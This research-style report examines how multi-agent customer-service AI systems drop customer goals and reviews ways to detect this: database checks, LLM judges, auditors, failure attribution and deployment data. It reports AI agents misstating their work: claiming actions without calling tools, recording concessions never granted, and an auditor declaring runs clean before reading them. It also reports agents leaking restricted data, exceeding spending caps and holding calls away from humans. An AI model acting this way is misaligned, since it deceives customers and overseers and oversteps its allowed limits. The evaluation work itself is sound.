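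On long ledgers of 100 transactions, the single agent processed 2.0 million input tokens per ledger because it had to reread its growing history at every step. The divided system, which used fresh agents, processed 0.2 million. Both generated about the same number of tokens. Anthropic's experience with multi-agent systems was the reverse, probably because the task was different. An agent handling a short refund has little history to reread.

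An earlier pilot with the same model is closer to the phone customer's problem. The researchers began with instructions to end the answer to an arithmetic question with a line in a set format, and put irrelevant text between these instructions and the question. With no extra text, the model got 5.5% of the answers wrong and never left out the line. With about 63,000 tokens in the context, it got 6% wrong but left out the line in 51 of 200 answers. In 47 of those 51, the number was correct.

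Similarly, a single service agent could calculate the refund correctly but fail to follow an instruction to answer every part of the customer's message. The test used one small model and one formatting instruction, so we can't use it to estimate how often this would happen. But it shows that length can cause the pattern from the start of this example, where an agent does the main task correctly and drops another requirement.

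### Comparisons of one agent with several

LangChain's *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* (2025) compared single-agent and multi-agent designs on retail customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, with tools and instructions added from unrelated subjects. The single agent's accuracy fell sharply once there were two or more extra subjects, and it used more tokens as more were added. Systems with specialists used roughly the same number of tokens however many subjects there were. Specialists that took over the conversation did slightly better and used fewer tokens than those that had to reply through an orchestrator.

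This is good evidence that using specialists protects an agent from irrelevant instructions. It is weaker evidence about customers with several problems, because each task needed only the retail specialist, so the orchestrator never had to split a request.

The information passed to specialists also affected performance. LangChain removed the orchestrator's routing messages from the conversation that specialists received, and let the orchestrator forward a specialist's reply without rewriting it. Together with other adjustments, these changes raised the orchestrator design's score by nearly 50%. The routing messages had cluttered the customer conversation that the specialists needed. In Ganz and colleagues' programming experiments on handoffs, stronger models similarly did best when they received the original task without a weaker model's transcript.

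A specialist that gets only the latest message is likely to miss part of the customer's request. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) examined two samples of conversations with general AI chatbots. In 52.0% of the first and 48.9% of the second, some aspect of the user's request appeared only in earlier messages. This is a good reason for a service desk to pass on everything the customer has written, even if it leaves out the lookups and internal notes.

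Comparisons outside customer service give mixed results. Anchan and Sen report that Tran and Kiela found that a single agent matched or beat several agents on questions that require combining facts, when both could use the same number of tokens. They also describe Jwalapuram and colleagues' audit of six systems that design their own division of labour. Asking one model the same question several times and combining the answers beat these systems on nearly every task, often for less than a tenth of the cost.

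In the same audit, dividing the work helped GPT-5 on a task that involved working through investors' transactions buried in long price tables. Experts designed a system that handled each investor separately, and GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5 while the cost rose by about 16%. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 22.1 to 22.6, presumably because it made too many mistakes even with a short context.

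The experts could separate the investors because one investor's result didn't depend on another's. The phone customer's requests are harder to separate, because an honest answer to the threat depends on what the company finds out about the billing fault.

### What specialists offer

The strongest argument for specialists is that a single agent would need long instructions. In the *Instruction Stacking Collapse* experiment, models neglected many of their instructions when given 20 at once, and a phone company's rules for refunds, contracts, repairs and identity checks could easily exceed that number. A single agent with all of them in its context might forget the customer's threat, or remember it but break a refund rule.

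But a company can get much of this benefit without a second agent. Anchan and Sen point out that, in their model, a single agent that clears its context between separate parts of a task is equivalent to several agents. It still risks losing something each time it does so. The phone company's agent could load the refund rules, pay the $30, then replace those rules with the ones for billing faults, keeping the customer's original message throughout.

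Giving separate agents different permissions can limit what each one can do if something goes wrong. A customer who tricks an agent into breaking its instructions can't get money from it if it has no tool for paying refunds. If one agent handles everything, the same trick could expose every tool. Separate agents also let a company restrict who can change the agent that pays out money.

When work is divided among agents, the protection comes from software limits, which can also apply to a single agent. A payment tool capped at $40 per customer enforces that limit whichever agent calls it. Without such limits, dividing the work gives little protection. Ma and colleagues found that specialists leaked restricted information and that service agents with separate budgets exceeded a shared cap.

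### Which losses come from division

When a router picks "refund" as the only label, or a handoff replaces a condition the customer set with a description of their mood, part of the request is lost because the work is split between agents. A single agent wouldn't need to choose one label or summarise the message for a colleague. It might still misread the message, but it could reread the customer's exact words at any point. The phone customer wrote two sentences, and a few short lookups would settle the refund, so a single capable agent would probably keep this goal better than the divided service did.

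In a long contact, however, dividing the work can help. If the fault takes dozens of lookups to trace, a single agent may forget the threat, while a specialist can still take it into account if the handoff includes it. Requests that arrive in pieces or change midway also cause losses in a single agent, and Zhang and colleagues' control shows that the number of turns explains only a small part of them. Dividing the work could increase these losses if the customer's correction reaches one specialist after another has already acted on the old request.

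Some goal drift comes from how the company rewards and records success, rather than from dividing the work among agents or from long conversations. A single agent that earns points for fast refunds has the same reason to ignore the threat as the billing specialist did. If the platform treats the customer's silence as a resolution, it will record a success under either design. Replacing the specialists with one agent would leave both rules in place, so the company would have to change them separately.

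## How a dropped goal can be detected

A phone company that tests its billing specialist will probably give it tasks such as "Refund the duplicate $30 charge on this account" and check that the money goes back. The specialist in the double-charge example would pass, because the test's input doesn't include the customer's threat to cancel. Testing the other specialists this way won't reveal the problem if none of them receives the threat.

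Testing the orchestrator alone can detect a dropped goal only if the answer key covers the whole message. If the key for the phone customer's message is just "billing", an orchestrator that picks billing is scored as correct even if it drops the rest of the request. A test for goal drift therefore has to start with the customer's own words, run the whole system and compare the outcome with what the customer wanted.

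To compare ways of detecting a dropped goal, suppose the phone company handles the double-charge case twice. In both runs, it has already repaid the duplicate charges from the two earlier months. In the refund-only run, the billing specialist refunds $30, confirms the refund and closes the case. In the full run, the service also finds a duplicate payment instruction on the account, removes it and tells the customer what went wrong and why it won't happen again.

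### Checking the final records

τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues released in 2024, puts an agent in conversation with a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. The benchmark can also check for particular actions and apply assertions written in plain language, according to Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*. A successor, τ²-bench (2025), gives the simulated customer tools too, so the customer can change things during the conversation.

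A database check takes little effort to run, is repeatable, and catches an agent that announces a refund without issuing one. It gives a score of 1 if the final state of the database matches the expected state and 0 otherwise, so any two runs that leave the same records get the same score, whatever the agent told the customer. Answering a customer's threat to cancel may not change any field in the database, in which case a run that issues the refund but ignores the threat would pass.

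The full run could fail if the expected state contains only a $30 refund, because removing the payment instruction would then be an unexpected change. Cao and colleagues found conflicts of this kind in τ-bench, where some task definitions left out legitimate alternatives, so the database check penalised an alternative that a plain-language assertion accepted. They also found accidental successes, in which the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never carried the action out.

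A single pass is also weak evidence. On the shop tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of attempts but got only 58% of tasks right in all four attempts. With an independent 79% chance of success on every attempt, the second figure would have been 39%, so the failures were concentrated in particular tasks. A company that repeats its tests can find the kinds of request its service regularly gets wrong.

### Checking the procedure

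Cao and colleagues' own method examines the whole run. It separates the agent's actions into reading records, changing records and talking to the customer, and checks them against each other and against company policy. Six requirements decide whether a success counts:

- The agent's actions follow the policy.
- Its statements about the policy are correct.
- It has done what it says it has done.
- It reports the data in the records accurately.
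- It respects the customer's stated preferences and interprets the customer's information correctly.
- It answers every direct question or explains why it can't.

Each requirement scores 0 or 1, and the method multiplies these scores by the benchmark's own result, so a single violation turns a success into a failure. GPT-5 acted as the judge, with access to the policy, the correct answer to the task and the full transcript.

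Between 27% and 78% of the successes recorded by τ-bench involved at least one violation. When a stricter rule excluded those successes, GPT-5's success rate on the shop tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral Large 3's fell from 68% to 16%, dropping it from above Kimi-K2-Thinking to below it. Each agent worked alone with simulated customers, so none of the violations came from dividing the work among agents.

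In one recurring error, GPT-5 said it was going ahead with an action the customer had confirmed, but never called the tool. This error would matter a great deal to the phone customer, whose service agent could write "I've asked our technical team to look into the double charges" without contacting anyone. The procedure check would catch this by comparing the agent's message with its tool calls.

In the refund-only run, the agent made no such promise. The refund was permitted, the agent described it accurately, and the customer hadn't asked a direct question. The ignored threat could violate only the requirement about stated preferences, and only if the judge treats "if you can't stop this I'm cancelling" as a preference. On the airline tasks, failures to respect the customer's intent or answer questions made up only 2% to 11% of the violations, depending on the model. Either the agents rarely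 ignored what customers wanted, or these two checks rarely detect it.

### Comparing the conversation with a list of goals

An LLM judge can also read the conversation, the changed records and a list of the customer's goals, and mark each goal as met or unmet. The score is the fraction of stated goals that were met. The refund-only run gets 1/3, because the customer has the money back but the company has neither fixed the billing nor answered the threat. The full run gets 3/3, but nobody can be sure about the billing until the next bill arrives, so a sensible scoring rule would also allow "not yet known".

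The fraction alone doesn't show which goal the service dropped. A run that fails to handle the refund and one that fails to handle the threat both score 2/3, but they need different fixes. A company should therefore keep the mark for each goal as well as the total.

The score also depends on who writes the list. If the judge uses the orchestrator's list, and that list contains only "refund $30", the refund-only run scores 1/1 and the judge repeats the omission it was supposed to find. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses failed runs using success criteria that a model writes from the user's request alone, so the criteria don't depend on what the agents did. The model writing the criteria may still overlook the same half-sentence as the orchestrator, particularly if both roles use the same model with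 similar instructions.

In a test, the author can list the invented customer's goals before any agent sees the message. This is probably the most reliable list a company can get, although the gaps in τ-bench's task definitions show that even careful authors leave things out. In a live service, the company doesn't know the customer's goals in advance, and the customer may not mention all of them.

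### Complaints that come out gradually

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) simulates complaints in which the customer knows more than the agent. Its 2,500 scenarios are built from public complaints on the social network X about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride-hailing and delivery companies. A model plays the customer and has the full story. The agent starts with the company's record and an opening complaint, and learns more only as the customer responds to what it says. The conversation continues until the customer accepts a resolution or gives up.

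Agents often offered compensation before they knew much about the complaint. Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations. Before the first offer, customers had disclosed on average 19% of the relevant information to Qwen, 21% to GPT-4o mini and 26% to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the researchers gave agents the full story at the start, the agents engaged more directly with the complaint and scored higher for how they treated the customer, how they handled the process and what they offered. They also offered somewhat more money, so they hadn't been generous simply because they lacked information.

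A list of goals compiled from a transcript can miss some when the agent makes an early offer, because closing the case quickly prevents the customer from explaining the rest of it. Suppose a customer has four goals and mentions only one before accepting a voucher. A judge that sees only the transcript would score the run 1/1, while a judge that knows all four goals would score it 1/4. An agent that asked questions, learned all four goals and met three would get a lower transcript score of 3/4.

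The customer's acceptance is not enough to detect a dropped goal. For hotel complaints, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o reached agreement with the customer about equally often (76% and 77%), but their average quality scores were 2.39 and 2.85 out of 5. For shops, Qwen3-32B reached agreement more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (94% against 86%) but had a lower quality score (3.30 against 3.68).

Refunding the phone customer's $30 is the easy part of the complaint, since disputes about wrong charges were among the ten best-handled of the 184 complaint categories. Finding out why the charge keeps recurring is harder and belongs with the worst-handled categories, which often required repeated follow-up or further investigation.

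Ng and colleagues tested single agents without company tools or full policy manuals, and did not compare them with human service staff. Annotators with service work experience rated the simulated customers' realism at 4.12 out of 5 on average. The study can't show how often real customers accept an offer and later regret it, because each simulation ends with the chat.

### What the customer does next

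After a chat, a company can also count how many customers contact it again about the same problem within a set period, and how many cancel. These counts don't depend on a judge's opinion or a list of goals, and they can reveal a failure that doesn't show in the transcript, such as a repair that didn't work.

The counting period has to be long enough for the problem to recur. With a seven-day count, the refund-only run would look like a success, because the fourth double charge won't appear until the next bill. The company also has to link the customer's chat to a later phone call and distinguish a repeated complaint from a new question.

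Cancellations are even harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the customer had a 40% chance of leaving if the agent ignored the threat and 20% if the agent answered it. Suppose 100 such customers threaten to leave, and the service ignores half of them. Then 20 of the 50 ignored customers leave, as do 10 of the 50 who get an answer. Two-thirds of the departures follow an ignored threat, but the company can't tell which ones from the cancellations alone. It also can't use cancellations to find the 30 ignored customers who stay.

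Later behaviour is therefore better for comparing two versions of a service than for judging a single case. With these rates, the company would need about 80 customers in each group who had threatened to leave to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A small company might take months to get that many.

### The double charge under each method

The table applies all these methods to the two runs.

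| Method | Refund-only run | Full run |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the billing specialist alone | Pass | Pass |
| Final records, expecting only the $30 refund | Pass | Fail, because the account has an unexpected change |
| Final records, expecting the refund and the removal of the duplicate payment instruction | Fail | Pass |
| Procedure check | Pass, unless the judge treats the threat as a stated preference | Pass |
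| Judge with the orchestrator's one-item list | 1/1 (100%) | 1/1 (100%) |
| Judge with all three goals | 1/3 (33%) | 3/3 (100%), subject to the next bill |
| Later behaviour | No result that day; 40% chance that the customer leaves | No result that day; 20% chance that the customer leaves |

The stricter database check separates the two runs, but only because of the billing fault. A service that removed the duplicate instruction and ignored the threat would also pass. A judge with the complete list is the only check with same-day results that reliably covers the threat, and it can make mistakes.

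### How often judges are wrong

Ng and colleagues compared GPT-5's quality scores for 200 conversations with those of three human annotators. The correlations between GPT-5's scores and the combined human ratings ranged from 0.79 to 0.83, about as high as those between individual annotators. On the five-point scale, GPT-5's scores differed from the human ratings by 0.35 to 0.42 points on average.

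Four models also judged the same conversations. Each scored agents from its own model family higher than the other judges did. The difference was smallest for GPT-5 (0.09 standard deviations) and largest for Llama 3.3 70B (0.27). The judges ranked the agents in much the same order, but a company comparing two similar services would do better to use a judge unrelated to both.

In Cao and colleagues' study, people confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen errors that the judge had reported (89%). They also reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge had downgraded from success to failure, and agreed with 94% to 95% of those changes, depending on the agent. Both checks covered only cases the judge had flagged, so they measure how often the flags were right but not how many errors the judge missed, which matters at least as much for detecting a dropped goal.

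Even a fairly accurate judge produces many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contacts contain a dropped goal, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of the other contacts. It flags 45 real failures and 95 sound contacts, so only about a third of its flags are right. It also makes the failure rate look like 14% when the true rate is 5%. If people have measured the judge's two error rates on a sample, the company can correct the total:

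true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

This recovers the overall rate, but someone still has to review the 140 flagged contacts to find the 45 customers who need help.

### Finding the step that lost the goal

To find where its service dropped a goal, a company can start with MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent system failures that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. The types include withholding information from another agent, ending too early and checking incompletely, any of which could describe a lost cancellation threat. MAST comes with a collection of 1,642 records of runs from seven agent frameworks, on work such as programming and mathematics. An LLM judge labeled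 the full collection, and Ma and colleagues found 105 exact duplicates in it.

A label such as "incomplete checking" names a kind of failure, but an engineer also needs to know which step to change. Failure attribution research aims to identify the decisive error, which Liao and colleagues define as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. In the double-charge case, the decisive error is the step where the orchestrator split the message if it omitted the threat there, or the step where the case was closed if the refund displaced the other goals.

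When asked which step caused a failure, current models often pick the wrong one. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and step. Its short runs average 9 steps and its long ones 29.

| Model | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs | Right agent, short runs | Right agent, long runs |
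|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 65% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 57% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 62% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 67% | 82% |

Random guessing would find the right step about 11% of the time in a 9-step run and 3% in a 29-step run, so the models extract useful information. But the percentages are based on only about 63 short and 28 long runs, and the gap between 25% and 39% is four runs. The failed runs may also differ from those of current systems. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) appears to describe the same collection and reports 184 runs, all by agents using GPT-4o.

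Exact accuracy may understate how useful the answers are, since an engineer directed to step 6 will probably notice an error in step 5. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another attribution benchmark, therefore also reports how often the answer falls within a fixed number of steps of the error.

Part of the difficulty seems to be getting the answer out of the model. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models as they processed a failed run. For Qwen 7B on short runs, the classifier found the right step 48% of the time, compared with 14% for the best of three prompting methods. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from labelled runs in the same benchmark. A company can use this technique only with models whose internals it can access.

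Liao and colleagues instead trace how an error spreads. Their method maps which earlier steps each step took information from, then works backwards from the bad result to select up to four steps that may have caused it. A model then judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. They report step accuracy 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points above the previous best on the two parts of Who&When. Because the method doesn't rerun the system with the corrections, a company would still have to test the proposed fix.

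All these methods start after somebody has noticed that a run failed. If the platform records the refund-only run as "solved", nobody will look for the step that went wrong.

### An auditor that doesn't know what failed

Ma and colleagues' auditor, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, can look for failures in a run without being told that the run failed. It receives the trace and the simulated workplace's roles, policies, permissions and documents. For each problem it reports, it must name the interaction where the failure arose, explain how the failure developed and what requirement it broke, and quote the steps that prove it. A program then checks that the cited steps and quotations exist.

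Each of the five workplaces was built to allow one specific failure. The auditor inspected 100 runs and reported a problem in all 44 that contained the planted failure. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 runs. If all 33 were false alarms, only 57% of the runs it flagged contained a real problem.

The 56 runs were clean only in that one specific failure hadn't happened. In one compensation run, the agents kept within the $40 cap, but a retention agent with no tool for changing accounts closed its ticket with a note that it had granted concessions, including a fixed price of $49.99. A later agent told the customer that the concessions were still active, although its lookup had just returned no records. The auditor was right to report that nobody had carried out what the customer was promised.

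Sixteen of the 33 came from the contract-review workplace, where the auditor flagged every run without the planted failure. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a real weakness of that workflow, which usually lost the reviewer's identity before approval. Errors are also common in successful runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates between agents. Failed debates differed mainly in whether the agents recovered from their errors. Agents kept a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

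Counting all 33 as correct would be too generous. GPT-5 mini reviewed the 37 findings from these runs, but its review is a weak check because it upheld every one. Ma and colleagues describe only four of them in detail. In a separate set of runs, recorded after they had repaired the workplaces, they sorted 30 unexpected findings themselves, judging 14 to be related risks and 14 to be operational failures. They couldn't establish any material harm for the other 2.

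Detection depended heavily on the model. With the same instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro also caught all 44 planted failures and Kimi K2.6 caught 41, but Grok 4.20 Reasoning caught only 18. Grok's logs show that it issued commands to inspect the trace and then reported runs as clean before the output arrived, a problem that a company would miss if it counted only completed audits.

The strict report format helped more with verifying findings than with detecting failures. With a short free-text prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol still reported problems in all 44 runs, but its citations were fully correct for only 42 of 87 findings, compared with 80 of 81 in the strict format. Correct citations let an employee reviewing a flagged contact go straight to the evidence.

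Ma and colleagues also ran the auditor on 100 runs from the MAST collection, and it reported a problem in 29. They had no reliable answers to compare these reports with, so the result doesn't measure the auditor's accuracy. One reported problem closely resembles a case where agents lose a condition set by the customer. The task was to count edits up to June 2023, but a web-browsing agent returned a total that included data up to 2025, and the orchestrator gave that total as the final answer.

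The auditor looks for broken requirements, but the phone company may have no rule that an agent must answer a cancellation threat. The auditor might then miss the run that dealt only with the refund, or report it only if it noticed the mismatch unprompted. Giving the auditor a list of the customer's goals would make the requirement explicit, but the company would again depend on whoever wrote the list.

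### The cost of reading every trace

These audits averaged about 304,000 input tokens and a little over seven minutes each. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, that is about $0.30 per contact, nearly a third of the $0.99 that Intercom charges for a resolution. A short refund chat would cost less to audit, but a company with 10,000 contacts of this length a day would need about 3 billion tokens to check them all.

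A basic version of the auditor's map of who communicated with whom, and when, cut input tokens by 22% and time by 26% compared with having no map, and the auditor still found all 44 planted failures. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) locates the faulty step in a known failure using a lightweight method that generates no text. It took 79% less processing time than the fastest method based on a language model, and was more accurate at finding the step on Who&When.

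Companies can also read only a sample of contacts, but a random sample often misses rare failures. If 1 contact in 1,000 contains an ignored cancellation threat, a sample of 500 has a 39% chance of including at least one. The company would need to read about 3,000 contacts for a 95% chance.

A company can spend less by running a simple filter on every customer message to flag signs that the customer may leave, and sending only the flagged cases to a full judge. The filter should use the customer's own words, because a handoff note may contain only "customer frustrated". The company also needs to check a random sample of the contacts the filter didn't flag, to estimate how many threats to leave it misses.

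## Evidence from deployed systems

A phone company can run these checks on its own customer contacts, but outsiders rely on what companies and their suppliers publish. A trace from a live system can show that an agent dropped a request and at which step. A company's own measurements can show that customers needed fewer transfers or came back less often, but seldom what happened to any one request. Surveys record the failures that managers noticed, and an anecdote shows only that something happened once. Few live traces are public, and much of the other evidence comes from companies that sell these systems.

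### Ten weeks of sessions from one agent platform

One study of live traces comes close to addressing the question, although it covers a general agent platform, not customer service. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) introduce Drift-Bench++, a test of whether agents keep up with what users want. To see whether the problems in the test also occur in practice, they analysed 16,596 sessions from a commercial platform they call ProdAgent. Its users hand long-running tasks to agents, which call outside tools and report back. The researchers don't say whether several agents shared a session.

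The platform regularly samples sessions to monitor quality, and the researchers used ten weeks of these samples. They kept only sessions with at least two messages from the user, because a correction makes sense only in relation to an earlier request.

The platform had already listed each user's explicit wants (stated requirements about content, format or constraints) and implicit wants (requirements inferred from the task's context). Its method for doing this is confidential. Two LLM judges from different model families then decided whether the user's later messages repaired, revised or changed the original request. Approvals, answers to the agent's questions and ordinary next steps didn't count. The main analysis used only sessions on which the judges agreed, and 23.7% of those were misaligned. On average, misaligned sessions took more tool calls and got lower quality scores.

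The study counted what users did next, so it doesn't show how often agents missed an explicit or implicit want. Users who misstated a request or had a new idea count as misaligned, even if the agent then did everything they asked, while a user who never noticed an omission counts as aligned. The phone customer, who wrote one message and left after the refund, wouldn't be in the sample.

The rate for all sessions also depends on how often the judges agreed. If they agreed on 80% of sessions, for example, the overall rate could be from 19% to 39%.

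### Three live services with several agents

The clearest example of a deployed system losing legitimate requests at the routing step is Concierge, the travel assistant of LATAM, the largest airline in Latin America. Its orchestrator delegates to specialists in subjects such as flights, bookings and insurance. LangChain's *Customer Experience (CX) Agents in Production* (2026) reports that the system at first classified 13% of messages as out of scope. LATAM's team read the traces and found that 95% of these messages were legitimate requests, for example about check-in or baggage. The team had assumed that users were testing the agent or asking about unrelated things. After LATAM added a customer-care specialist, the out-of-scope rate fell to 1%.

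By these figures, about 12% of all messages made real requests that no specialist covered (0.13 × 0.95). About the same share of daily messages now goes to the new specialist, so the router seems to be sending these requests to the right place, though this doesn't show that passengers get what they asked for. LATAM could find the lost requests because the system had labelled the whole message "out of scope". A count of out-of-scope messages would miss the phone customer's cancellation threat, because "billing" is in scope.

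Lyft has seven or more support agents that handle about 270,000 interactions a month. It reports a deflection rate of 65% and a resolution rate of 35%. Deflection usually means that the customer didn't reach an employee, while Lyft counts a resolution only if the agent solved the problem from start to finish. If both rates cover the same interactions and every resolved interaction was also deflected, then in 30% of them, or about 81,000 a month, the customer didn't reach an employee and the agent didn't fully solve the problem. The deflection rate alone would not show this gap. Some of these customers may have found the answer themselves, but others may have had their requests dropped.

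Lyft's rules for testing its agents could add to this group. Under these rules, an agent should push back the first time a customer asks for a person and transfer the customer only after a second request, so a customer who asks once and gives up never reaches an employee.

Fastweb + Vodafone, an Italian telecoms company, is the closest of the three to the invented phone company. Its assistant, Super TOBi, serves nearly 9.5 million customers and uses an orchestrator and specialist agents for areas such as billing, roaming and sales. LangChain reports that Super TOBi is correct 90% of the time, resolves 82% of requests and has helped reduce transfers to employees. LangChain doesn't define "resolved", give the size of the reduction or say how many customers cancelled.

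All three companies use LangChain's products, and LangChain presents them as successes. The LATAM case is more credible than most such stories because it includes a failure.

### What companies found in live experiments

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns customers to the old system or a new one and compares the results. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) used one to compare a single new support agent with a scripted bot in about 35,000 conversations.

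| Share of conversations | Scripted bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Handled automatically | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customer asked for an employee | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |

The new agent raised automation by 17.5 percentage points, to 80.8%, but lowered five-day repeat contacts by only 2.9 points, to 39.8%. If these rates cover the same conversations, at least 20.6% of the new agent's conversations were both automated and followed by another contact within five days (80.8 + 39.8 − 100).

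The new agent's advantage shrank from 5.2 points after two days to 2.9 after five. Over those three days, another 10.9% of its customers came back, compared with 8.6% of the bot's. This could mean the agent only postponed some problems, although the returning customers may have had new questions.

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Airbnb's customer service system. A single model used to decide what to do and write the reply. Now an orchestrator makes the decisions and a smaller model writes the reply. In a test with 2,674 users, replies that offered to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, while actual transfers barely changed (8.56% and 8.20%). The rate at which users solved their problem themselves rose by 5.1 points, but the 95% interval runs from −2 to +12, so the true effect could be zero.

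The engineers also ran real requests through the new system without sending its replies to customers. In 6,945 cases, the old system had identified a particular item, such as a reservation, and the new one hadn't. The new system still answered correctly in 48% of these cases. It transferred the customer in 3.9% and asked a clarifying question in only 1.4%. In the other 47%, it gave an answer that wasn't fully correct. These were unusually difficult cases, so 47% isn't the failure rate of the whole service, and an incorrect answer isn't necessarily a dropped request.

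Zhao and colleagues also report that when the orchestrator passed on only the sources that the reply would cite, the writing model lacked context such as why an action was unavailable. Airbnb now passes on the orchestrator's earlier decisions too. They don't report how often the missing context caused a bad reply.

Nubank, a Brazilian bank, replaced an agent that handled only card deliveries with one that covers a wider range of card problems. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) report in *Screen Before You Serve* that the self-service rate, the share of sessions in which the customer completed the case without asking for a person, rose by 4.90 points. Satisfaction, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who wouldn't, rose by 36.69 points. The broader agent may have done better because fewer requests fell outside its job, but Nubank also revised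 the agent's instructions, so the test can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Nubank later changed the model that ran the new agent. The self-service rate rose by another 8.82 points, but satisfaction didn't change significantly. The second change would look more successful than the first if self-service were the only measure.

Average satisfaction scores can also hide a drop in satisfaction for one kind of complaint. *CARE* (2026) reports that a food-delivery service's new model scored higher than its predecessor on satisfaction for complaints about late deliveries (+4.33 points) and food quality (+5.87), but lower for those about refunds and compensation (−3.29). Each category had few ratings, so these differences may be due to chance. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026) reports that a single model raised satisfaction and reduced transfers to employees in a 14-day test in online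 retail.

### Headline figures from retail and telecoms

Best Buy, the American electronics retailer, told investors in May 2025 that AI tools had lowered its contact costs and reduced call transfers, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). PYMNTS adds that the share of calls resolved without a person rose by more than 50%. *Best Buy's blueprint for agentic customer care*, an event page from Best Buy's supplier Google Cloud, puts the share of calls resolved at 35%. If 35% is the share after the increase, and the increase is relative, the earlier share was about 23% or lower.

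None of these accounts says how much transfers fell or how many agents handle a call. Fewer transfers could mean that the first agent solves more problems, or that it keeps customers even though it can't help them. Data on repeat calls would help distinguish the two, but Best Buy's published figures don't include it.

Google Cloud also publishes results for three North American telecoms companies. *AT&T elevates customer experience with Gemini Enterprise for CX and BigQuery* reports that AT&T resolved 20% more inquiries through full automation. According to Google Cloud's pages on the other two companies, Bell Canada's assistant resolved more than half of over 16 million interactions without a person, and AI agents resolve 30% of calls at TELUS. These figures don't measure how many customers later cancelled.

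AT&T also gave its agents a 60-day memory so that customers don't have to repeat themselves. If the phone customer had complained about each double charge, the memory would include at least the previous month's complaint. An agent could then see that an earlier refund hadn't solved the problem.

### Failures, surveys and anecdotes

McKinsey's *When AI voice agents struggle* describes failures at two unnamed organisations. A financial technology company tried to automate all its customer service, and satisfaction fell while complaints rose. The problems included agents that misunderstood what callers wanted. A supplier promised a healthcare organisation that it would automate 80% to 90% of customer service within 24 months, but had designed the system for simple questions. Callers were often emotional and raised several topics, and the system retained context poorly. That resembles the phone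 customer's case, but McKinsey gives no call records or counts and doesn't say whether either system used several agents.

McKinsey also warns that agents rewarded for keeping calls away from employees hold on to calls they should transfer, which leads to more repeat calls and lower satisfaction. This is the consultancy's judgement from experience, and its article includes no measurements to support it.

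Sinch, which sells communications software, commissioned a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders. According to ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*, 74% had rolled back or shut down a customer-service agent. The leading reasons were exposure of customer data (31%), false statements or risks to the brand (22%), and being unable to adequately check what the agent had done (16%). Dropped requests weren't among these leading reasons. The 74% may include trials or cover a smaller group, since only nearly two-thirds of respondents had agents in use.

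The figure was higher, at 81%, among companies that said their safeguards were fully mature. Sinch suggests that these companies find failures sooner. If so, the survey partly measures how well companies look for problems, and a problem few companies look for would rarely appear as a reason.

According to figures cited by PYMNTS, 96% of contact-centre leaders believe that context survives a handoff from AI to a person, while 83% of consumers say they still have to repeat themselves. The two groups weren't describing the same handoffs, but the gap suggests that leaders are a poor source on what context is lost in handoffs.

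Anecdotal evidence suggests that an agent with a sales target can still deal with a complaint first. Salesforce describes one of its own sales agents contacting a customer who had signed up for a webinar. The customer complained that the webinar had left topics out. The agent apologised and supplied relevant information before returning to the sale, which it closed. However, Salesforce chose this example to promote its product.

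Ordinary software faults can also interrupt a case. Zendesk's *Service Incident October 22 2025 Multiple pods Issues with AI Agent tickets* (2025) attributes the incident to errors in moving tickets between stages, wrong information from an outside system and timing problems that created duplicate tickets. If a fault like this stopped the phone customer's case from reaching an employee, the result could look like goal drift even though no agent had misread the request.

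### Why a dropped cancellation threat rarely becomes public

None of these accounts documents a live service dropping a customer's threat to cancel. The table shows how close the main ones come.

| Case | Who reported it | Several agents? | Was a customer's goal lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProdAgent | Zhang, Chao and colleagues, from ByteDance and the University of Notre Dame | Not stated | Users corrected or changed requests, but the study didn't count losses |
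| LATAM | LangChain, a supplier | Yes | Yes, when no specialist covered the request |
| Lyft | LangChain, a supplier | Yes | Possibly, among deflected but unresolved contacts |
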